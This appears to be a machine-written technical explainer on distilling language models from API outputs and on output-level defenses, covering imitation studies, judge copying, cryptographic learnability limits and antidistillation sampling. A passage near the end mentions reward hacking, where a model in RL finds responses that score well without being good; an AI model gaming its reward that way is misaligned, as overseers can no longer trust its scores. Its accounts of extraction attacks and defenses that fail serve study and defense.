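# Whether useful model outputs can be made hard to distill

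## Copying a model by training on its outputs

Distillation trains one machine-learning model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when the student and teacher have different owners. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps its best language models on its own computers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send in a prompt and get text back. The customer never sees the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, but can keep the text and train another model on it.

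Companies care because a rival can train on a model's outputs to copy abilities that were expensive to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Governments care about who ends up with those abilities, and about copies that lack the original's safeguards. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points to a White House memorandum and a bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, both from April 2026, but also calls distillation a common practice among AI developers.

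### From probabilities to text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name, in a setting with no adversary. The goal was to compress a large model, or an ensemble of models, into one small enough to serve many users. The paper starts from the observation that a trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and that these small probabilities carry information. A pictured BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

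"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of whether a small network improves by learning to match a large one's outputs, using images of handwritten digits. A small network trained on the correct labels made 146 errors on the test images, and a large one made 67. When the small network (the student) also had to match the probabilities given by the large one (the teacher), it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its learned bias against answering "3". It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

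To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and his coauthors flattened the distribution:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$ (its logit), $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all classes $j$. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher $T$ raises the probabilities of unlikely classes relative to those of likely ones. The student trains at the same raised temperature and uses $T = 1$ after training.

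A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Carried over to language models, in the form that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give for a single position, the 2015 loss summed over a response is

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

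where

- $x$ is the prompt, $t$ is a position in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that position;
- $V$ is the vocabulary and $a$ is one candidate token in it;
- $q(a \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the teacher's probability that $a$ comes next, and $p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the student's;
- $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, which training adjusts to make $L_{\text{full}}$ small.

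The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

An outside customer can rarely compute this, because it needs $q$. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed APIs do not expose the teacher's scores. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, token probabilities were widely available early on, until many providers restricted them for fear of extraction. The customer is left with the tokens that the teacher actually produced, $y_1, y_2$ and so on, and with a shorter loss:

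$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*, this formula is the same as the first, except that the teacher's distribution gives probability 1 to the token in the text and 0 to every other token. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example prompts and responses.

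If the teacher samples from its unaltered probabilities, hiding those probabilities makes the student's training signal noisier but doesn't change it on average. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 35% of the time. One response shows only one of the two words, but a thousand responses show both in roughly the right proportion. In general, when the teacher samples this way, the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over many responses equals the average of $L_{\text{full}}$ over the same responses.

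The practice of training on a teacher's text goes back to machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a large teacher model translate its training sentences, kept the best translation that search found for each, and trained a small student model on the results. In German–English, the top translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, on English–German, students trained on the teacher's translations did better than students trained to match its word-by-word probabilities.

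The method has hardly changed since then, though its scale has grown. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a convenient example because the Chinese company DeepSeek owned the teacher model and published the details. The company fine-tuned six existing models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes each over 800,000 examples.

### What a teacher can release

Answers are only one of the things a customer can collect.

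- Token probabilities, where the provider still returns them, score the alternatives that the teacher did not choose as well as the one it did.
- An answer (an essay, a proof, a working program) gives the student one example of a good response.
- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. It shows the student how to break a problem down as well as where to end up.
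- A grade is the teacher's verdict on another model's work. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had prompted Claude, Anthropic's model, to mark answers against a rubric.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, add tool-use sequences and error corrections, and argue that an imitator can in principle build a dataset from any interface that reveals what a model can do. A distiller cares about an output's learning value, which is how much training on it improves a student at the task in question. Longer and cleverer outputs do not always have more learning value. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that small students sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short chains of reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate ones.

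Grades contain nothing to imitate, but they are useful for reinforcement learning (RL), one stage of training a reasoning model. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning on worked examples usually comes next, and this is the stage that uses distilled text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the RL stage, in which the model writes many responses to a hard question, and training then makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. RL requires some way of scoring attempts, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, or a stronger model's judgment, but it doesn't require an example answer to copy. A stronger model's judgment also has an advantage over its answers because it responds to what the student did, including mistakes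 that the teacher would never make and so never demonstrates how to recover from.

The stages can come in other orders. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by RL without first giving it worked examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the model checked its own work, but it also mixed languages and its output was harder to read. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on example data before the RL stage. Javaheri and colleagues count three rounds of distillation followed by RL in DeepSeek's account of its training. A student model that has just been distilled may therefore be only partly trained.

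### Three families of defense

An output-level defense is any measure that changes or withholds what the teacher returns so that students learn less from it. Account bans, usage limits and contract terms are not output-level defenses, because they do not change the text. Output-level defenses fall into three families, according to where they act.

Some defenses shift the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible next token before it picks one. The best-known example is antidistillation sampling (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which favors tokens that should harm a student model trained on them. A defender can also build the change into the teacher itself, as DOGe (2025) does by retraining the teacher's final layer.

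Other defenses rewrite the text once it is complete. A second model might paraphrase each response, or the provider might replace a fraction of the correct answers with plausible wrong ones. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested both. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential passages of a reasoning trace, with the aim of keeping the whole trace coherent.

The remaining defenses withhold part of the output. A provider can drop the token probabilities, cut responses off at a fixed length, or return the answer without the reasoning trace. It can also replace the trace with a shorter reasoning summary, which is what users of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models now get. Summarizing is also a form of rewriting, but it belongs here because any protection it gives comes from what the summary leaves out.

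Jiang sorts defenses differently, into perturbation, poisoning and throttling, and excludes methods that act while the teacher model generates text. *DistillGuard* therefore provides evidence about rewriting and withholding outputs but does not test antidistillation sampling.

### Measuring usefulness and leakage

A defense has to be judged on both how useful the outputs remain and how hard they are to distill, since a provider could stop all distillation by returning gibberish. Savani and colleagues call these two goals "nominal utility" and "non-distillability". Researchers usually measure the first by teacher accuracy, the share of benchmark questions, mostly mathematics problems, that the defended teacher still gets right. They usually measure the second by student accuracy, the share that a student gets right after training on the defended outputs. They compare student accuracy with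 the score of a student trained on undefended outputs and the score of the same student before any distillation.

In an invented example, a student model scores 30% on a mathematics test before distillation. After training on undefended outputs, it scores 57%, a gain of 27 points. After training on defended outputs instead, it scores 40%, a gain of 10 points. The defense therefore blocked 17 of the 27 points, or 63% of the gain.

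Jiang's measure of "distillation effectiveness" ignores the student's starting score, so it can understate how well a defense works. It divides the defended student's score by the undefended student's, which here gives 40/57, or 0.70. This could be misread as a 30% reduction in what the rival was after. But even a defense that blocked the entire gain would score 30/57, or 0.53, because the student could already answer 30% of the questions before training on the outputs. When the starting score is known, the share of the gain that the defense blocks is a better measure. It can exceed 100% if training on the defended text leaves the student worse than it was.

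Suppose the same defense lowers the teacher's accuracy for users from 80% to 76% (also invented figures). Jiang's "distillation cost" is the proportional loss, here 5%. It measures the harm to customers who only want the final answer, but it can miss other damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows defended traces that reach the correct answer through meaningless fragments and a jumble of languages. Such traces lose most of their value to a mathematics student who wants to follow the argument, even if the teacher's accuracy is unchanged. Allouah and colleagues want evaluations to report the quality of the traces and the cost of generating them alongside leakage, which seems right.

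### Four meanings of "hard to distill"

The 63% in the example is a score after one round of training on one text dataset. People who call a model hard to distill are making one of four stronger claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Impossible: no amount of defended output, however the rival processes it, would bring the student to 57%. Experiments can refute this claim but cannot establish it, since a failed attack always leaves room for a cleverer one.
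- Not worth the cost: the rival could get to 57% but would pay less by another route, such as distilling a model whose weights are public or doing more RL of its own. This depends on prices, and the starting price can be low. Jiang puts a small distillation at a few thousand queries and tens of dollars. A defense that forced such a rival to buy ten times as much text would raise the bill to hundreds of dollars, which would deter almost nobody. Campaigns that run to millions of queries are another matter.
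- Slower: the student gets to 57%, but later. A delay of some months is worth a good deal to a company that will have replaced the teacher by then. It is worth less to a government that fears a particular dangerous ability, which will be just as dangerous when it arrives.
- Provable afterwards: the student gets to 57% on schedule, and the provider can show where its abilities came from. One tool for this is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that a model trained on the text may pick up. Proof of this kind leaves the copy as capable as before, so its value depends on whether a court, a regulator or a customer will act on it.

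## The case that any useful output is usable training data

A rival who buys API access gets the same text as any other customer. The argument that output-level defenses must fail starts from this fact and has three premises.

1. The attacker sees whatever a paying user sees.
2. An output is useful to that user because it is correct or because it is informative about the task.
3. Learners improve by training on correct, informative examples.

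If all three hold, an output worth paying for is also useful training data, and a provider can't remove its training value without removing its usefulness to customers.

Javaheri and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical proof. A researcher may ask for a theorem's proof to use it, and a rival may ask for the same proof to train a model to prove theorems. The provider can hardly tell them apart from one request. Leaving out steps would make the proof worse training data, but the researcher would then have to fill in the gaps. Javaheri and colleagues do allow for defenses that cover a single subject. Anthropic blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to distill the model's skills in that field. This hardly counts against the argument, because a refusal doesn't help honest users either.

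Allouah and colleagues open their paper with the more general claim that the richness that makes a model's responses useful and transparent also makes its abilities easier to copy. Reasoning traces are only the most visible case, so hiding them does not remove the underlying problem.

The premise about access may understate what a rival can get, because customers publish what they receive. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, gathered about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website, and sent OpenAI no queries to get them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in its base model's training data contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI models, though DeepSeek says it did not include such text on purpose. A rival with an account can also ask again after a poor response, as honest users do.

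The other two premises fit together less well. A customer may be content with a correct output that doesn't show how to reach it, such as a diagnosis or the result of a calculation, while the premise about learners requires examples that are informative as well as correct. But a model can still learn from bare answers. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained only on the category a teacher model assigns to each input, and notes that full reasoning traces can reduce the number of examples needed. A provider that returns only answers may therefore increase the number of examples needed to copy its model without preventing copying.

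### Three strengths of the claim

People use the same premises to argue for claims that differ considerably in strength. All of these claims require the attacker to have a customer's access, but they depend on different parts of the rest of the argument.

The simplest claim, that every useful output teaches a student model something, is true of most ordinary outputs but not all. A student gains little from the solution to a problem it already solves every time, and some useful outputs provably teach nothing to any practical learner. Even where the claim holds, it should not worry a provider much by itself, since what an output teaches may be worth less than a rival paid for the output.

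A more alarming claim is that enough useful outputs transfer most of an ability. For this claim, students only have to improve on average, so a few useless examples do no harm. But it also assumes that the outputs together cover the ability and that the student can absorb it. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) shows how coverage can fail for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Developers usually run the teacher on a task, check the result, and keep only the successful runs as training examples. Running the teacher again after a failure helps if it failed by chance, but not if it misses the same necessary action every time. A student trained this way has no examples of the hardest tasks, however many outputs its developer buys.

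The claim that matters most to a company is that no defense it could afford to deploy would make distillation pointless. Distillation is worthwhile whenever it improves a rival's model more than spending the same money elsewhere would, even if most of an ability doesn't transfer. The claim requires that a text's usefulness and its value as training data come from the same features, so that spoiling one spoils the other. It also requires that customers won't tolerate the damage, which doesn't follow from the three premises. Javaheri and colleagues argue for this from competition, saying that users would leave a well-defended model for a less protected one that is easier to use.

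Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, but they don't claim that any useful output is usable training data. Their mathematical model treats an output's usefulness and its learning value as separate quantities. In it, the provider looks for changes that make its outputs less valuable to a student while keeping them within a set distance of the original model's. If usefulness and learning value were the same, no such changes would exist.

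### What imitation has transferred

Early results made copying look easy. In 2023 researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the open model LLaMA they had trained on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model. Similar models soon followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT. Some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

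Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the imitations scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower.

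The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation was asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. It gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss errors like these.

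The same paper also reports a narrower attempt at imitation that was more successful. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions test, and trained LLaMA on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on the test rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training the same model on the much larger general collection had lowered its score to 15. So in 2023 imitation could already transfer much of a narrow ability, although broad imitation failed at every amount of data the researchers tried. They thought that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly draws out knowledge it already contains, so they expected better base models to help far more than additional imitation data.

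Two results from early 2025 support this. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much stronger open model than LLaMA, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. In the same month, DeepSeek released its own distilled students. The table gives the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues report for both. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

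| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with control of thinking time | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (s1's teacher) | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
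| DeepSeek-R1 (its teacher) | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. Afterwards it solved 15, and its teacher solved 18. The student reached 17 when the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned, partly by making it continue past the point where it would have stopped. That technique is applied after training, so 15 is a better measure of what distillation transferred. With only 30 problems, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance, but a rise from 8 to 15 is unlikely to be.

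DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of its 671-billion-parameter teacher on AIME. If we take the Qwen model in the first row as a rough starting point (DeepSeek used a close relative of it), distillation closed about 86% of the gap to the teacher on AIME, but only about 58% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. This fits the explanation from 2023, since science questions depend more on facts that a student must already have.

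The figure of 1,000 examples understates how many queries were needed to build s1. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected traces for all 59,029 questions in their pool, so a provider counting queries would have seen tens of thousands. They then chose the 1,000 by difficulty, diversity and quality, dropping, among other things, questions that the Qwen model or a smaller version of it could already answer. In a separate comparison, a student trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000 and 53.3% for the full 59,000.

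The examples didn't all have to be correct, either. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces as correct, and they deliberately kept the rest to capture the process of reasoning. So the premise that learners improve from *correct* examples can be widened to include some incorrect ones. *PROOF-Gen*'s point about failed tasks applies to developers who discard the failures, and in mathematics at least, some failures are worth keeping. A provider might still gain by inserting errors deliberately, because it would choose errors that harm training, whereas the mistakes in s1's data came from a teacher working normally on hard problems.

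These results support the claim that enough outputs can transfer most of an ability if the ability is fairly narrow and the student already has a strong base. They don't refute Gudibande and colleagues' finding about broad imitation, because mathematical reasoning is closer to their narrow test than to everything ChatGPT could do. The quality of the open models that a rival can start from has changed most, and a provider has no control over that.

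Newer experiments use newer teachers but much smaller students. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the outputs that GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash return to customers. They found a "nontrivial" gain even for a passive student, one that trains on everything it collects without filtering or weighting. Javaheri and colleagues also used small students in their experiments with three commercial models. These experiments are good evidence that students can still learn from current commercial outputs, but the 2025 results remain better evidence of how much they can learn.

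### A teacher that only grades

All of these students learned by imitating text, but the argument also applies to a teacher that only grades responses, because those grades can be used as rewards in RL. Gudibande and colleagues noted that a rival might use the target model to score another model's responses, and listed this among the things that could change their pessimistic conclusion.

DeepSeek, for example, reports training a reward model for requests that, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key, such as requests for advice or a short story. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. To produce its training data, another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. It judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that position would not sway the result. DeepSeek kept 66,000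 pairs in which one response was clearly better, so DeepSeek-V3 made at least 264,000 judgments.

A reward model usually learns from such pairs by minimizing the average of

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(q, a^+) - R_\phi(q, a^-)\big)$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $a^+$ is the response the judge preferred, $a^-$ is the other response, and $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ standing for its weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. The judge contributes only the labels $+$ and $-$. The responses can come from any model, including the student.

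DeepSeek used this reward in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of RL. Over that round, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The round also used other rewards, so the gains can't all be attributed to the judge's verdicts. However, the largest gains came on tasks that have no answer key. DeepSeek used its own model as the judge, but a rival could use another company's model the same way, which is what Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing with Claude.

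Hundreds of thousands of grading requests would be expensive, and a provider might notice them. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rival can instead copy the judge and then grade for free. The method collects the judge's scores for individual responses and trains a small student model to predict them. It also turns the scores into comparisons and rankings without further queries. If the judge gave one response an 8 and another a 5, the student can learn that the first is better. This works because strong judges are fairly consistent. Comparisons derived from their scores matched their direct comparisons about 89% of the time.

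A student model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to copy GPT-5.4's scoring, gave exactly the same score out of ten 38% of the time and came within one point 59% of the time. When comparing two responses, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on which was better in 77% of cases, where guessing would get about half. A student trained on a random selection of the teacher's verdicts agreed in 56%. The highest agreement on comparisons across all the teachers was 87%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even when Sun and colleagues trained the student on scores for only 0.5% of their pool of questions, it still agreed on more than 70% of comparisons.

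These figures measure agreement with the teacher's verdicts, not the quality of a model trained on them. A model in RL tends to find responses that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code. It also found that training for too many steps with its preference reward led to reward hacking. A copied judge that differs from the original on nearly a quarter of comparisons has additional errors for a model to exploit. The copied judge should be most useful to a rival in work such as writing, where there is no answer key.

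Sun and colleagues also tested their method against a defense that perturbs the teacher's outputs. Following DOGe, they retrained the final layer of the teacher, a judge model, to preserve its performance while moving its token probabilities away from those of a proxy student, a small model standing in for the attacker's. The defense barely affected the students' performance. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's agreement on comparisons fell from 80.3% to 80.1%, and its exact matches on scores fell from 49.9% to 49.8%. A second student, built on Llama, lost less than one point on both. A watermark in the teacher's text was not detected in the students' text. On a test where a value above 4 signals a watermark, the teacher's text averaged 6.9 and the two students' text about −0.2.

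DOGe probably failed on grades because they leave a defender few acceptable outputs to choose from. An essay has thousands of acceptable wordings, and a defender can look among them for one that a student model learns poorly from. A score out of ten has one right value and perhaps two that are nearly right. DOGe was designed for longer text, so its failure here doesn't rule out a defense built for grades. For instance, a provider could round the scores or add noise to them, but customers would then get less accurate grades.

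## The case that outputs can be useful to people and poor for training

A reader wants one good answer and can skip over an odd phrase, but a student model trains on thousands of answers, and every token in them shifts its weights a little. Shifts in the same direction add up and determine what the student learns. People who design output-level defenses hope to exploit this difference by finding changes that hardly matter to a reader but strongly affect training.

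Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that usefulness and learning value can separate completely.

### Useful services that no practical learner can imitate

Suppose a company computes each employee's password from a username and a secret key, so it doesn't have to store them. Every password is correct and useful to its owner, but someone who collects ten thousand of them can't work out the next one. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) lists a scheme like this among the uses of its invention, now called a pseudorandom function. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen) mentions another use, message authentication, in which a short tag shows that nobody has altered a message.

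A pseudorandom function $f_s$ turns one string of $k$ bits into another, using a secret key $s$. Anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. To anyone else, it looks like a table that someone filled in by flipping coins. More exactly, for every efficient testing program $A$ and every polynomial $Q$,

$$\left|\Pr[A^{f_s} = 1] - \Pr[A^{R} = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{Q(k)}$$

once $k$ is large enough. The program may ask for the function's value at any inputs it likes, and then it outputs 0 or 1. The superscript shows what answers its questions, either $f_s$ with a randomly chosen key or a truly random function $R$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $k$.

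Goldreich and his coauthors also describe this as an exam. A learner asks for the function's values at as many inputs of its choice as it has time for, then picks a new input. It receives either the function's true value there or a random string, with equal probability, and has to guess which. No efficient learner can do noticeably better than a coin flip, even though recognizing the right output is much easier than producing it, which imitation would require.

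The function is hard to imitate even though a short program can compute it. The construction uses a generator that stretches $k$ bits into $2k$ random-looking ones. Computing $f_s(y)$ starts with applying the generator to the key $s$ and keeping the left half of the result if the first bit of $y$ is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The same step is then applied to the half that was kept, using the next bit of $y$, and so on through the last bit. For $k = 128$ there are $2^{128}$ possible inputs, but computing the output for any one of them takes only 128 steps.

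Digital signatures are a more familiar example. Many use a trapdoor function, which Kearns and Valiant describe in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* as one that everyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. An eavesdropper can produce unlimited examples of the reverse function by choosing an $x$, computing $f(x)$, and treating $f(x)$ as the input and $x$ as the output. If she could learn the reverse function from these examples, she could read other people's messages, so public-key cryptography works only if some functions can't be learned from examples. A signing service applies the secret reverse function to a condensed form of a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public function. In a secure scheme, a customer can collect any number of valid signatures without getting closer to forging one.

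Kearns and Valiant found the same difficulty in much simpler functions, including some that a simplified neural network can compute. An efficient method for learning these functions, even one only slightly better than guessing, would break the RSA encryption system. Their learner receives random examples, whereas a distiller chooses its own prompts. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended the result to learners that choose their queries. Generating text, as language models do, is also a different task from classifying it. Xiao (2010) proved in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* that if some things are hard to learn to classify, then some (possibly more complex) things are hard to learn to generate.

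All of these results depend on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, such as reversing RSA without the secret. Most of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. The results also cover only learners with limited time. *OML* (2024) includes a short proof that no protection works against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. When the number of inputs is finite, that attacker can query every one and store the answers.

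Some useful outputs are not usable training data. A digital signature, for example, is useful because it is correct, but it contains nothing that helps a practical learner produce the next one.

Reasoning and writing may differ from signatures, which are valuable because nobody else could have made them. An explanation is valuable because the reader can follow it, which means that its steps connect in ways the reader already partly understands and could use again. A student model trained on the explanation learns those same connections.

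A second reason for doubt is that a language model acquired its abilities by training on examples and by RL, so at least one practical learning process can produce them. No comparable process produces a secret key. A student model also starts with a lot of relevant ability, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed when they nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition by training it on 1,000 examples.

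But the teacher didn't learn its abilities from its own API outputs, and an ability that is learnable in general can still be hard to learn from one particular collection of text. A defender therefore doesn't need anything as strong as a pseudorandom function. There are many acceptable ways to write an answer, and it would be enough to find some that teach a student little in ordinary training or even make it worse.

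### Choosing words that set a student back

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) searches for such wordings one token at a time. For each token the teacher might write next, Savani and colleagues first ask whether a student trained on it would get better or worse at the task the provider wants to protect.

The provider can't test the rival's own student, so it uses a proxy student with weights $\theta_P$. It also needs to measure how bad the proxy is at the task. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of their training questions, had the teacher write ordinary reasoning traces for them, and measured a loss $\ell(\theta_P)$, which is higher when the proxy predicts those traces poorly.

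Now suppose the proxy takes one small training step on a candidate token $a$. Its weights become

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p_{\theta_P}(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $p_{\theta_P}(a)$ is the proxy's probability for $a$, given the prompt and the response so far. The harm that the token does is the change in loss:

$$\Delta(a) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

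A positive value means that training on $a$ makes the proxy worse. Computing this directly is impractical because it would take a separate training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, repeated at each word of each response.

Two shortcuts make it affordable. First, when the step is small, calculus gives

$$\frac{\Delta(a)}{\eta} \approx g \cdot \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p_{\theta_P}(a), \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

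The vector $g$ is the direction of change in the proxy's weights that most quickly makes the proxy worse at the task. It doesn't depend on the token, so the provider computes it once and stores it. This removes the repeated tests, but the provider still has to compute one gradient for every candidate token.

The second shortcut removes those gradients as well. The product on the right is also the rate at which the proxy's log-probability for $a$ changes as its weights move along $g$. The provider can estimate that rate by moving the weights slightly in both directions and comparing the results:

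$$\hat{\Delta}(a) = \frac{\log p_{\theta_P + \epsilon g}(a) - \log p_{\theta_P - \epsilon g}(a)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.01 in the experiments. One copy of the proxy is now slightly worse at the task and the other slightly better. A token gets a positive score if the worse copy is more likely than the better one to produce it. Running each copy once gives the scores for the whole vocabulary.

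The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$q'(a) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{\log q(a)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(a)\right)$$

where $q(a)$ is its ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defense. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally, and at higher values it gives up more of its own preferences to harm the student.

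For example, the teacher might normally continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 35% of the time. If $\tau = 1$, and $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ is 0.7 for "therefore" and 0 for everything else (invented values), the probabilities become 44% for "so" and 52% for "therefore". A reader wouldn't notice the change, but a student trained on thousands of responses wouldn't learn the teacher's original probabilities, because the responses weren't sampled from them.

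The exponential can also produce strange text. When $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ is 12, a token that the teacher would normally generate once in a million times has a 14% chance of appearing. Some of Savani and colleagues' traces contain irrelevant words, and at high strengths whole passages turn into nonsense.

### What antidistillation sampling achieved

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and a Llama model of similar size as the student. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, one setting lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. When ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student scored as little as 40%.

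Savani and colleagues compared this with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its word choices more random. When the higher temperature lowered the teacher's MMLU score by as much as ADS did, the student still scored about 52%. They also kept the sizes of the ADS scores but shuffled them among the tokens and flipped signs at random. They took the results as evidence that the computed scores contain useful information and don't just add noise.

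A simple model of training suggests why direction matters so much. Random disturbances push the student's weights in different directions and mostly cancel, so their total over $n$ examples grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, while the total of pushes in a consistent direction grows as $n$. If each example pushes the weights by one unit, then after 10,000 examples the consistent pushes would total 10,000 units and the random ones about 100. The student's losses fit this explanation. Its loss on the ADS traces fell during training, as usual, but its loss on ordinary traces for the held-out questions rose, so it could learn the ADS traces, but what it learned made it worse at the task.

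The method depends on the real student resembling the proxy. A Qwen proxy worked against a Llama student, and combinations within a single model family gave broadly similar results. However, the proxy and the main student both had about 3 billion parameters. The experiments don't test whether a defense built with a small proxy works against a student ten or a hundred times the proxy's size, which a provider would want to know.

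Stopping distillation completely reduced the teacher's accuracy much more than weakening it did. To push the student below its score before distillation on GSM8K, ADS had to bring the teacher's accuracy down to about 70%. Raising the temperature achieved the same only when the teacher fell to about 20%. ADS therefore preserves far more accuracy, but few customers would pay for a model that gets three in ten grade-school problems wrong. ADS also runs the proxy twice for every token. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this doubled the computation needed to write a response, though a smaller proxy would add less.

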